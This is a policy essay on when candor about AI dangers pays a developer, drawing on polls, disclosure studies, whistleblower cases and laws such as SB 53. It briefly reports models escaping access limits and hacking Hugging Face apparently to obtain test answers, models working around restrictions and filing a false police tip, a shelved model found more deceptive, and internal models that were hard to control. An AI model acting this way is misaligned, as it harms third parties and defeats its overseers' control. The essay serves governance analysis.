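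Young people don't seem to trust any one AI leader much more than the rest. In August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 people about nine AI leaders (Euronews, *AI has failed to win people's trust*, 2026). The respondents were 18 to 34 years old, and 30% trusted Elon Musk, 26% Google's Sundar Pichai and 24% Anthropic's Dario Amodei (TechSpot, *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least*, 2026). Some respondents may not have known who Amodei was, so these small gaps are weak evidence of which company people find most honest.

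In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), distrust outweighed trust for every organization in the survey, including news organizations and AI companies, but some did worse than the AI companies. Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular (YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*).

Other polls measure worry about AI, which is a different thing:

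- In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.
- Between September 24 and 28, AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults, and 64% said AI was developing too quickly (Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).
- In an Economist/YouGov poll from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)).

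In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents worry about human survival and 74% have little or no trust in AI leaders, so at least 47% are both worried and distrustful. But a person could worry because they believe a company's warnings, and trust the company more for giving them. A rise in worry is therefore not evidence that candor has reduced trust in a company.

Public worry about AI doesn't necessarily change with the news either. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, even though OpenAI had disclosed a serious security incident in July.

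Such low trust could make candor more valuable, since confessing helped only disreputable companies in Fennis and Stroebe's experiments. But people who don't trust AI leaders at all may also be quick to see a confession as a tactic.

### Four revelations in 2026

While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several advanced models, the models found a previously unknown vulnerability and escaped the limits on their internet access. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosted data related to the test, apparently to get the answers. OpenAI disclosed this on July 21 and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*.

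Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and the two companies investigated it together, so OpenAI could hardly have counted on keeping it secret. The study of job applicants by Krylova and colleagues suggests that people get more credit for confessing when discovery is unlikely. If so, OpenAI should have received relatively little credit for its disclosure.

Two days after the disclosure, members of Congress introduced two bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and its sponsors cited the incident. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports. It built on a draft from June, so the incident can't be the only reason for it.

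Another developer might conclude that disclosure invites regulation. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities because they feared automatic punishment. His colleague Chris Parker compared the problem to product recalls, where a firm may know of a defect that customers and regulators can't see. Parker thinks firms need both a reward for disclosure and a credible penalty for failing to act.

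Anthropic also disclosed problems with its own models. On October 9, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

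Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The false tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Experiments on confession vary who speaks first, but they rarely vary how long the speaker waits. The police cared about the two-month wait. Anthropic didn't notice the tip for part of that time, which is a failure of monitoring, and only the delay after it noticed could be a failure of candor. Outsiders can tell the two apart if a company publishes the date on which it discovered a problem.

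The third story came out through the press, but the coverage included the company's explanation. On September 28 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI later said that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

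This was partly good news for OpenAI, because it had caught the problem before selling the model. Similarly, a battery firm that scrapped a design after its own tests would have to explain the fault, but no customer would have used the battery.

The clearest case of third-party disclosure came on November 24, when Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

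An article about what employees fear is weaker evidence than leaked research like Facebook's, and "many" could mean dozens of people or hundreds. But if one of these models later caused serious harm, the article would help show that people inside the company had foreseen the danger, and the harm would look preventable.

These episodes differ in how dangerous the problem was, who suffered and how bad the company looked, so none is a controlled test of whether a company benefits from disclosing a problem first. The polls also cover AI leaders as a group, so they can't show whether OpenAI lost less trust by announcing the Hugging Face intrusion than it would have if only Hugging Face had announced it.

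### What companies usually disclose

Episodes that make headlines are a poor guide to how often companies admit AI problems. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *Whose Risks Count?*, collecting 9,001 reported incidents since 2016 in which AI had caused harm and 18,229 company filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In these filings, companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important.

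For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after. Allmendinger and colleagues used AI models to sort the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and samples of the results mostly matched a human coder's. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. The companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%) themselves.

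The table shows how often companies failed to disclose the relevant type of risk, by kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Earlier incidents | Incidents since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as false answers or security flaws | 61% (2016–2019) | 19% |
| Discrimination or toxic content affecting groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% |
| Harm to society at large, such as disinformation | 99% (before 2024) | 96% |

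Disclosure has improved much for the first two kinds and hardly at all for the third. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. The victim of a privacy violation can sue, but a society that is slightly worse informed can't easily do so. This fits the small reputational penalties firms suffered for harming outsiders.

The 1.7% figure isn't a fair measure of how often companies admit problems. A company can admit a problem on its website without mentioning it to investors, and many incidents are too small to matter to a company the size of Alphabet. The standard for matching incidents to filings is also lenient, because a general warning about inaccurate chatbots counts as disclosure of the risk behind any particular false answer.

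Even after an incident, the warnings rarely became more specific. When a company had disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident, it left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made only unspecific changes in another 44%. Meta added AI agents to its list of possible risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialized. Such wording can come close to downplaying the risk, since readers told that something might happen may assume it hasn't. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that Facebook would pay $100 million for misleading investors about the misuse of user data.

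Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked beyond financial filings to company websites, governance policies and other public documents. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. Of the largest 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 was 62%, with a margin of error of eight percentage points.

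Companies were least open about some of the most serious risks. None of the largest 100 acknowledged that competition might lead developers to neglect safety, and only 4% acknowledged that AI might acquire dangerous capabilities. A panel of 272 experts had put both among the risks likely to cause the most severe harm by 2030. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

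OpenAI and Anthropic appear in neither study because both samples include only publicly traded companies. This is a serious gap, since Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet. The two studies describe large companies that make or use AI, and the leading developers may be more or less candid than those companies.

### Whether disclosure earns any credit

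Saeri and colleagues argue that companies that disclose AI risks gain little credit and may invite criticism, because disclosure isn't yet normal. When so few companies report, outsiders can't tell whether a company that doesn't report is managing its risks well or not at all.

Suppose five of ten AI companies manage their risks well, and only those five could publish a convincing report. If one publishes, four of the nine silent companies are still well run, so a reader's confidence in a silent company falls only from 50% to 44%. If four publish, just one of the six silent companies is well run, and confidence falls to 17%. The argument therefore explains quite well why companies now lose so little trust by staying silent.

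The argument is less convincing about the company that discloses. In the example, readers would completely trust the first company to publish, because no badly run company could have produced its report. Real disclosures earn less trust, partly because they are easy to copy. Any company can write that AI "may produce inaccurate results". Saeri and colleagues counted what companies said and didn't measure how anyone reacted, so their point about credit is a reasonable conjecture rather than a finding.

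Share prices provide a little evidence. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Tianqi Jiang and three co-authors, who found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risks. Investors may be rewarding candor, or they may have already marked the shares down when the company disclosed the risks. If a company loses 2% of its value on disclosure and another 1% after the incident, it loses as much in total as a company that discloses nothing and loses 3% on the day of the incident.

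No experiment seems to have tested this directly on AI developers yet. The experiments on confession used defendants, politicians, doctors and soft drinks, and people may react differently to a company whose own staff say they struggle to control its product. Researchers could give two groups the same account of the Hugging Face intrusion, crediting the news to OpenAI for one group and to Hugging Face for the other, and tell a third group nothing about it. They should also ask what participants think of OpenAI's rivals.

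### Blame that spreads to other AI companies

*Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) reports that people tend to lose trust in other AI systems after one fails, and that they blame a company more if it has overstated what its AI can do. Its examples include Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and an accident involving one of Cruise's driverless cars.

When a scandal at one AI company makes people trust its competitors' systems less, those competitors don't always lose business. Someone who reads about Claude's false police tip may become warier of ChatGPT, or may switch to it. Volkswagen's scandal seems to have hurt other German carmakers more than they gained by winning its customers. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for AI companies, and making one would be hard while their sales are changing so fast for other reasons.

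Blame can also spread through legislation. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but the bills that followed would also apply to other developers of powerful AI. A company that has never had such an incident could have to pay for audits because a competitor had one. Each company therefore has an interest in how carefully its rivals behave, but it may also be less grateful when one of them admits to an incident.

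### The suspicion that warnings are marketing

A company that says its AI could be catastrophically dangerous also implies that its AI is extraordinarily capable, and critics have long suspected that companies give such warnings for this reason. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and drew publicity and accusations of hype. It released the full model that November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse.

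The suspicion matters even if it is wrong, because in the mock trials confessing stopped helping once jurors heard that it was a tactic. A warning can be sincere and good for business, so proof that a company benefits from it wouldn't show that the danger is invented.

Some disclosures are better advertisements than others. The Hugging Face incident was embarrassing, but it also showed that OpenAI's models could find a previously unknown flaw and break into another company's systems. A false tip about unsolved murders shows no ability that would attract customers, so Anthropic's report of it is harder to explain as marketing, though the company may still have hoped to look honest.

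Actions that cost money are more informative than words. Suppose people think a company is equally likely to be sincere or seeking publicity, and that 90% of sincere companies and 70% of publicity seekers would issue a warning. A warning should then raise their confidence that the company is sincere only from 50% to 56%. If 30% of sincere companies but only 3% of publicity seekers would cancel a major release over safety, a cancellation should raise it from 50% to 91%. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is this stronger kind of evidence, unless the model was also a commercial disappointment.

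Two other pieces of evidence count against the idea that the warnings are only marketing. The employees in the Axios report expressed their fears inside the companies, not to customers. And the large listed companies that Saeri and colleagues studied almost never mention misalignment or dangerous capabilities, though one would expect them to do so more often if talk of catastrophe were an easy way to sell AI. However, listed companies have to worry about how investors and courts will read such statements, while a young company raising money from people who want to back the most powerful technology may expect to gain more from them.

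Whatever the companies intend, frightening warnings don't seem to make the general public want AI developed faster. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. A large majority, 86%, supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The warnings may still appeal to investors, recruits and business customers, whose reactions these polls don't measure. This could be tested by describing a company to such people, with its risk warning for some and without it for others, and asking both groups how capable they think its models are and how much they would pay to use them.

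## When candor pays an AI developer

A developer that finds a serious danger in its own model can disclose it and accept a sure loss, or keep quiet and risk a larger one. Let D be the loss from disclosing the danger, and C the loss if the developer conceals it and somebody exposes it, both measured relative to keeping the secret for good. Let p be the revelation probability, the chance that the information comes out while people can still penalize the developer.

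Silence costs C if exposure comes and nothing if it doesn't, so its average cost is p × C. For a firm that counts only expected losses, candor pays when

p × C > D, or p > D ÷ C

With the illustrative values D = 40 and C = 100, p must exceed 0.40.

The firm loses D now but may not lose C until years later. If exposure comes after five years and the firm discounts future losses at 15% a year, the present value of C falls to 100 ÷ 1.15⁵, or about 50, and the threshold rises to about 0.80. If exposure takes longer than about six and a half years, silence is cheaper even when exposure is certain. A rate of 15% is high for an established company, but a start-up that has to raise money this year, or a manager who expects to leave before the risk is exposed, may discount future losses at least that steeply.

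The formula is crude. If C would bankrupt a firm, it may prefer the certain loss even when p is below the threshold. Concealment can also leave a danger unfixed, as it did at Boeing, and C should then include the accidents that follow. C also varies widely between scandals, with estimates ranging from about 2% to 38% of a firm's value.

### Leniency, rivals and lawsuits

The table changes one thing at a time from the starting case. All the numbers are illustrative.

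| | D | C | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Regulators reduce penalties for firms that report themselves | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Opponents use the disclosure in a lawsuit | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| The public spreads a fifth of the blame across the industry | 40 | 80 | 0.50 |

If rivals would also lose 60 from exposure and 10 from disclosure, the industry as a whole gains from candor once p exceeds 50 ÷ 160, or about 0.31. But the firm that holds the secret has no more reason to count its rivals' losses than Volkswagen had to count BMW's, so it doesn't disclose until p exceeds 0.40.

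Disclosure has some drawbacks particular to AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that developers use for their own research. Disclosing details about these models could reveal a company's research strategy to competitors or push them to automate their own research faster. Admitting that the models work with little human oversight could also attract regulators' attention.

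Lawsuits are a more recent worry. On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily in its opening pages on the companies' own warnings, and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's filing to go public, which said that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover.

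A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that warnings add to D, but the addition may be small. Meta is a defendant too, even though the complaint's opening quotes only mild remarks from Mark Zuckerberg about safety and keeping control of AI. The groups also cite cyberattacks by the companies' models, which would be evidence even if no executive had warned of anything. A company that sells shares can also get into trouble for leaving out a serious risk, because American securities law treats a misleading omission of an important fact as fraud.

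### How often corporate fraud comes to light

The best evidence on p comes from accounting. Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001. Its former clients had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors examined those companies for similar fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses this extra scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden.

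They assume that Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, an assumption that earlier research supports. They compare how often past fraud came to light in the two groups. If 3% of the former clients were found to have committed fraud, but only 1% of other companies were, then at most a third of the fraud at those other companies was coming to light.

Their best estimate is one-third, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. It varies with the definition of fraud, from 29% for cases auditors exposed to 52% for cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission took action over a company's accounts. These figures are upper limits, because even the extra scrutiny must have missed some fraud. But some frauds at the other companies may have surfaced later, so the chance of eventual exposure could be higher.

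In the starting case, with a 33% chance of exposure (p = 0.33), a developer can expect less harm from silence than from disclosure. Disclosure would be the better choice only if it did less than a third as much harm as exposure.

The value of p could be quite different for an AI developer that hides a dangerous test result than for a company that falsifies its balance sheet. An outside auditor must examine every listed company's accounts, and AI developers have had no equivalent. But once a developer releases a model, millions of people can stumble on the same flaw. A model's own actions can also expose the danger, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders have far fewer chances to notice a problem in a model that stays inside the company, so p should be lower for that model.

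### Employees and outside testers

When a model stays inside the company, exposing its risks depends mostly on employees. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least two-thirds first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. Half began by telling someone inside the organization. Employers retaliated in 57% to 67% of cases.

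Among the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the median duration was three years. With a three-year delay and the same 15% discount rate, candor pays in the starting case only if the probability of exposure is above 0.61. In about a quarter of the 19 cases, the wrongdoing lasted eight years or more, and with a delay that long, candor doesn't pay even if exposure is certain.

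The sample contains only famous people who succeeded, so it can't show how many employees knew of something and said nothing. That figure would be the most useful one for estimating p.

Even so, small changes in employees' willingness to speak can matter a lot. If 50 people know of a test result and each has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If each has a 2% chance, the chance of at least one disclosure is about 64%. In the starting case, that difference is enough to make candor the better choice. This calculation assumes that the 50 people decide independently, but they don't, because colleagues fear the same managers and one person's leak may encourage others.

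Money can keep employees quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Most people would find $2 million hard to give up, and the public doesn't hear criticism from those who sign.

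Outside testers can also find what a company has missed or kept quiet. Charnock and colleagues describe how a member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. But developers usually choose their testers and decide what they may see, and a confidentiality agreement can stop testers from publishing. A company with something to hide can choose not to invite any testers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a legal safe harbor to protect outside evaluators who test models in good faith.

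### The law in December 2026

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties for the developers it covers:

- publish a framework for managing the risks of their frontier models;
- post a report before making a new frontier model available to others;
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
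- report critical safety incidents.

The assessments cover models that a company uses only internally, and developers must submit summaries of the assessments every quarter. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, these summaries are confidential. This keeps D low, because a developer can inform the state without alarming customers or alerting competitors. But the public learns nothing unless officials act or somebody leaks the information.

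Late changes weakened the bill. Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a trivial addition to C for companies of this size, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that the amendments also narrowed who is eligible for those protections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law protects employees' warnings only if the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who fears a smaller disaster, or can't tell how large it would be, has less reason to feel safe speaking up.

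The first year exposed other gaps. SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had already faced the consequences of disclosing that incident, so a stricter rule would mostly have placed new burdens on competitors that hadn't. OpenAI may have had better motives, but we would expect the same change of position from a self-interested company.

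A month later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might itself have violated SB 53. According to the group, the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not the group is right, it could make the complaint only because OpenAI had made a public commitment, so outsiders knew what to look for.

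New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency and incident reporting for frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In Europe, a code of practice asks developers to describe how they use their models, including to build or test other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies which facts about internal use developers should make public.

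Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals under discussion on December 4: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in force. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

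Federal protection for AI whistleblowers was also still a proposal in August, when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed the options. Existing protections for private-sector workers mostly apply to reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking, and many of the worst AI risks aren't illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had put nearly identical language into an amendment to the annual defense bill that would also cover contractors.

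### Why silence should give a firm away

Economic theory suggests that silence should often hurt a firm right away, even if nobody exposes the secret. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that when a firm can prove the facts, a skeptical audience should treat its silence as bad news.

Suppose ten developers have models with safety scores from 1 to 10, one at each score. Each can publish its true score or say nothing, but can't lie. If all ten stay silent, customers assume the average, 5.5, so the developers scoring 6 or more do better by publishing. The silent ones now average 3, so the developers scoring 4 and 5 have a reason to publish too. That brings the average down to 2, so the developer scoring 3 publishes, and then the one scoring 2. Only the developer scoring 1 stays silent, and customers can infer its score.

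The reasoning fails when the audience can't tell whether a firm has anything to disclose, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose the market also includes ten developers that have never tested their models, whose true scores average 5.5, and customers can't tell them from the developers hiding a result. Developers that score 5 or more still publish, but those that score from 1 to 4 stay silent. The 14 silent developers average about 4.6, so customers expect about that score even from the developer whose model scores 1.

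Dye's result gives a firm a reason not to look for problems. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a possible fault in an email, an opposing lawyer may later use it. They also cite Grimshaw v. Ford (1981) as a precedent for companies losing in court over dangers they had discussed internally. A developer that never runs a test avoids this legal risk and can truthfully say it knows of no problem.

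People may also be too trusting even when they know that the other side is hiding something. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a game where a sender saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or withhold it. The sender earned more if the receiver guessed high, while the receiver earned more by guessing correctly. Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, much as the theory predicts. But many receivers guessed too high when the number was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on how they had done. Senders seem to have expected this, since their predictions of receivers' guesses were accurate on average.

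An article at VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence", meaning what a company's failure to disclose may imply. That is easier for restaurant hygiene than for advanced AI, because diners get plenty of feedback on restaurants that don't display their grades, while the public may never learn what a silent AI developer knew.

If silence costs the firm S even when the secret holds, the condition for candor becomes

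p > (D − S) ÷ (C − S)

With S = 15 in the starting case, the threshold falls from 0.40 to 25 ÷ 85, or about 0.29. In Grossman and Milgrom's models, S is at least as large as D for every firm but the worst, so candor is the better choice even if nobody will ever find out. With a trusting or confused audience, S is close to zero.

### When nobody can check the danger

Some information about catastrophic AI risk fits this framework quite well. If a model escaped from its test environment in 3 runs out of 100, someone can leak the logs and an outside tester can repeat the runs. A memo's date and recipient list show who was sent it and when. For facts like these, p may be well above the one-third estimated for corporate fraud if many employees can see the logs or the memo, since only one of them has to leak it.

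Nobody can verify Amodei's 25% estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Whether AI goes well or badly, the outcome would be consistent with either a 5% or a 25% risk. A leaked memo could expose a damaging lie by proving that an executive privately believed the risk was 25% while telling the public it was 1%, but it wouldn't prove what the risk actually was.

The argument that silence reveals bad news therefore fails for such estimates. Any developer can announce a 1% risk without losing anything or being contradicted, so neither the announcement nor its absence is very informative. Some developers may really have no estimate. S is then close to zero, and the firm has to rely on p alone.

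Both possible outcomes also raise the threshold. If no catastrophe comes, the warning may look like a false alarm, which adds to D. If one does come, the developer, its customers and the courts may no longer exist, so the event that proves the danger real would bring no penalty. With an ordinary product, a disaster is one of the main ways a hidden danger is exposed, and many people are still alive to sue the company.

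Suppose three-fifths of the chance of revelation comes from leaks, audits and minor incidents, and two-fifths from a catastrophe that leaves nobody to penalize the firm. Only the three-fifths counts toward p, so the total chance that the danger becomes known must be higher before candor is the firm's better option. The table adds one complication at a time to the starting case, again with illustrative numbers.

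| | Total chance of revelation must exceed |
|---|---|
| Somebody can penalize the firm however the danger comes out | 0.40 |
| Two-fifths of the chance is a catastrophe with nobody left to act | 0.67 |
| The warning also costs 10 more, because it may look false | 0.83 |
| Any penalty also comes five years later | Never pays |

Smaller disasters cause a milder version of the same problem. A firm can't lose more than it is worth, so if a company worth $300 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, about 70% of the harm is missing from C. Insurance often helps in such cases because insurers must pay for accidents, so they assess a firm's risks before selling it a policy and charge riskier firms more. If Anthropic is right that the industry can't cover the worst AI incidents, insurance won't provide that check for the incidents where it would be most useful.

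Even a selfish developer has a strong reason to make its model safe, since its owners and managers would also suffer if the model destroyed the world. But if the company thinks it can make the model safe on its own, it may see no need to tell anyone how worried it is. It may also believe that a rival would build the same model anyway.

### Rules that would lower the threshold

Requiring tests and written records would deal with the problem Dye identified. If the law requires every developer to run a test by a certain date, outsiders know that each one has a result, so silence becomes suspicious again. Casper and colleagues propose 15 rules that would produce evidence without restricting what companies may build, and nine of them require developers to register models or document things such as risk assessments or shutdown procedures. Another rule would let courts compare a defendant's records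 with those of its competitors, so a company couldn't protect itself by writing nothing down. They recognize that the evidence might lead to stricter regulation later, as some companies fear, but think a democracy shouldn't be shielded from information about its own products.

Stronger protection for employees would raise p, and so would rewards. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty. American financial regulators pay 10% to 30%. This would work poorly under SB 53 because the largest possible reward would be $300,000, much less than the equity Kokotajlo stood to lose. The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. That could bring the chance that a regulator finds out about test results close to 1, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

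A regulator can fine a company for failing to report a danger, for example by omitting a risk assessment, even if the danger never causes harm. The regulator also doesn't have to wait for a disaster that could leave no courts to enforce the fine. But the fine has to be large to change a company's decision. If p is 0.30 and D is 40, the loss from exposure must exceed 133 for candor to be the better choice, so a fine would have to add about 33 to the original 100. If 100 stands for $10 billion, that is $3.3 billion, more than 3,000 times SB 53's maximum.

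Lawmakers could also reduce D with lighter penalties for self-reporting or with disclosure rules that apply to every developer, since a company loses fewer customers by admitting a problem when its competitors have to publish theirs. A rule that kept sincere warnings from counting as proof of fault in court would reduce the fear of lawsuits like the one in San Francisco. The rule would need narrow wording, or companies could protect incriminating memos by presenting them as warnings.

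These rules apply to the evidence behind an estimated probability of catastrophe, such as test results, incidents and the reasoning in internal assessments. None of them makes the probability itself verifiable. A law could require a developer to give regulators its estimate and the grounds for it, and punish a company whose private estimate was very different from the one it reported. But companies could respond by never putting their private estimates in writing.

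### The duty to warn

A developer's duty to warn people doesn't depend on whether p exceeds D ÷ C. A manager who calculates that a fatal fault will probably stay secret still has no excuse for hiding it. The formula includes the people a model might kill only to the extent that they, or somebody acting for them, can cost the company money. A danger to people with no such power would barely change the result, though it would matter just as much morally.

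The duty also has limits that the formula leaves out. Charnock and colleagues note that details of a company's safeguards could help attackers, or the models themselves, get around them. A developer that has found a weakness in its safeguards may owe the details to a regulator and to others who can fix it, while telling the public only that the weakness exists and how serious it is. Whom to tell, and how much, is a separate question from whether telling them is profitable.
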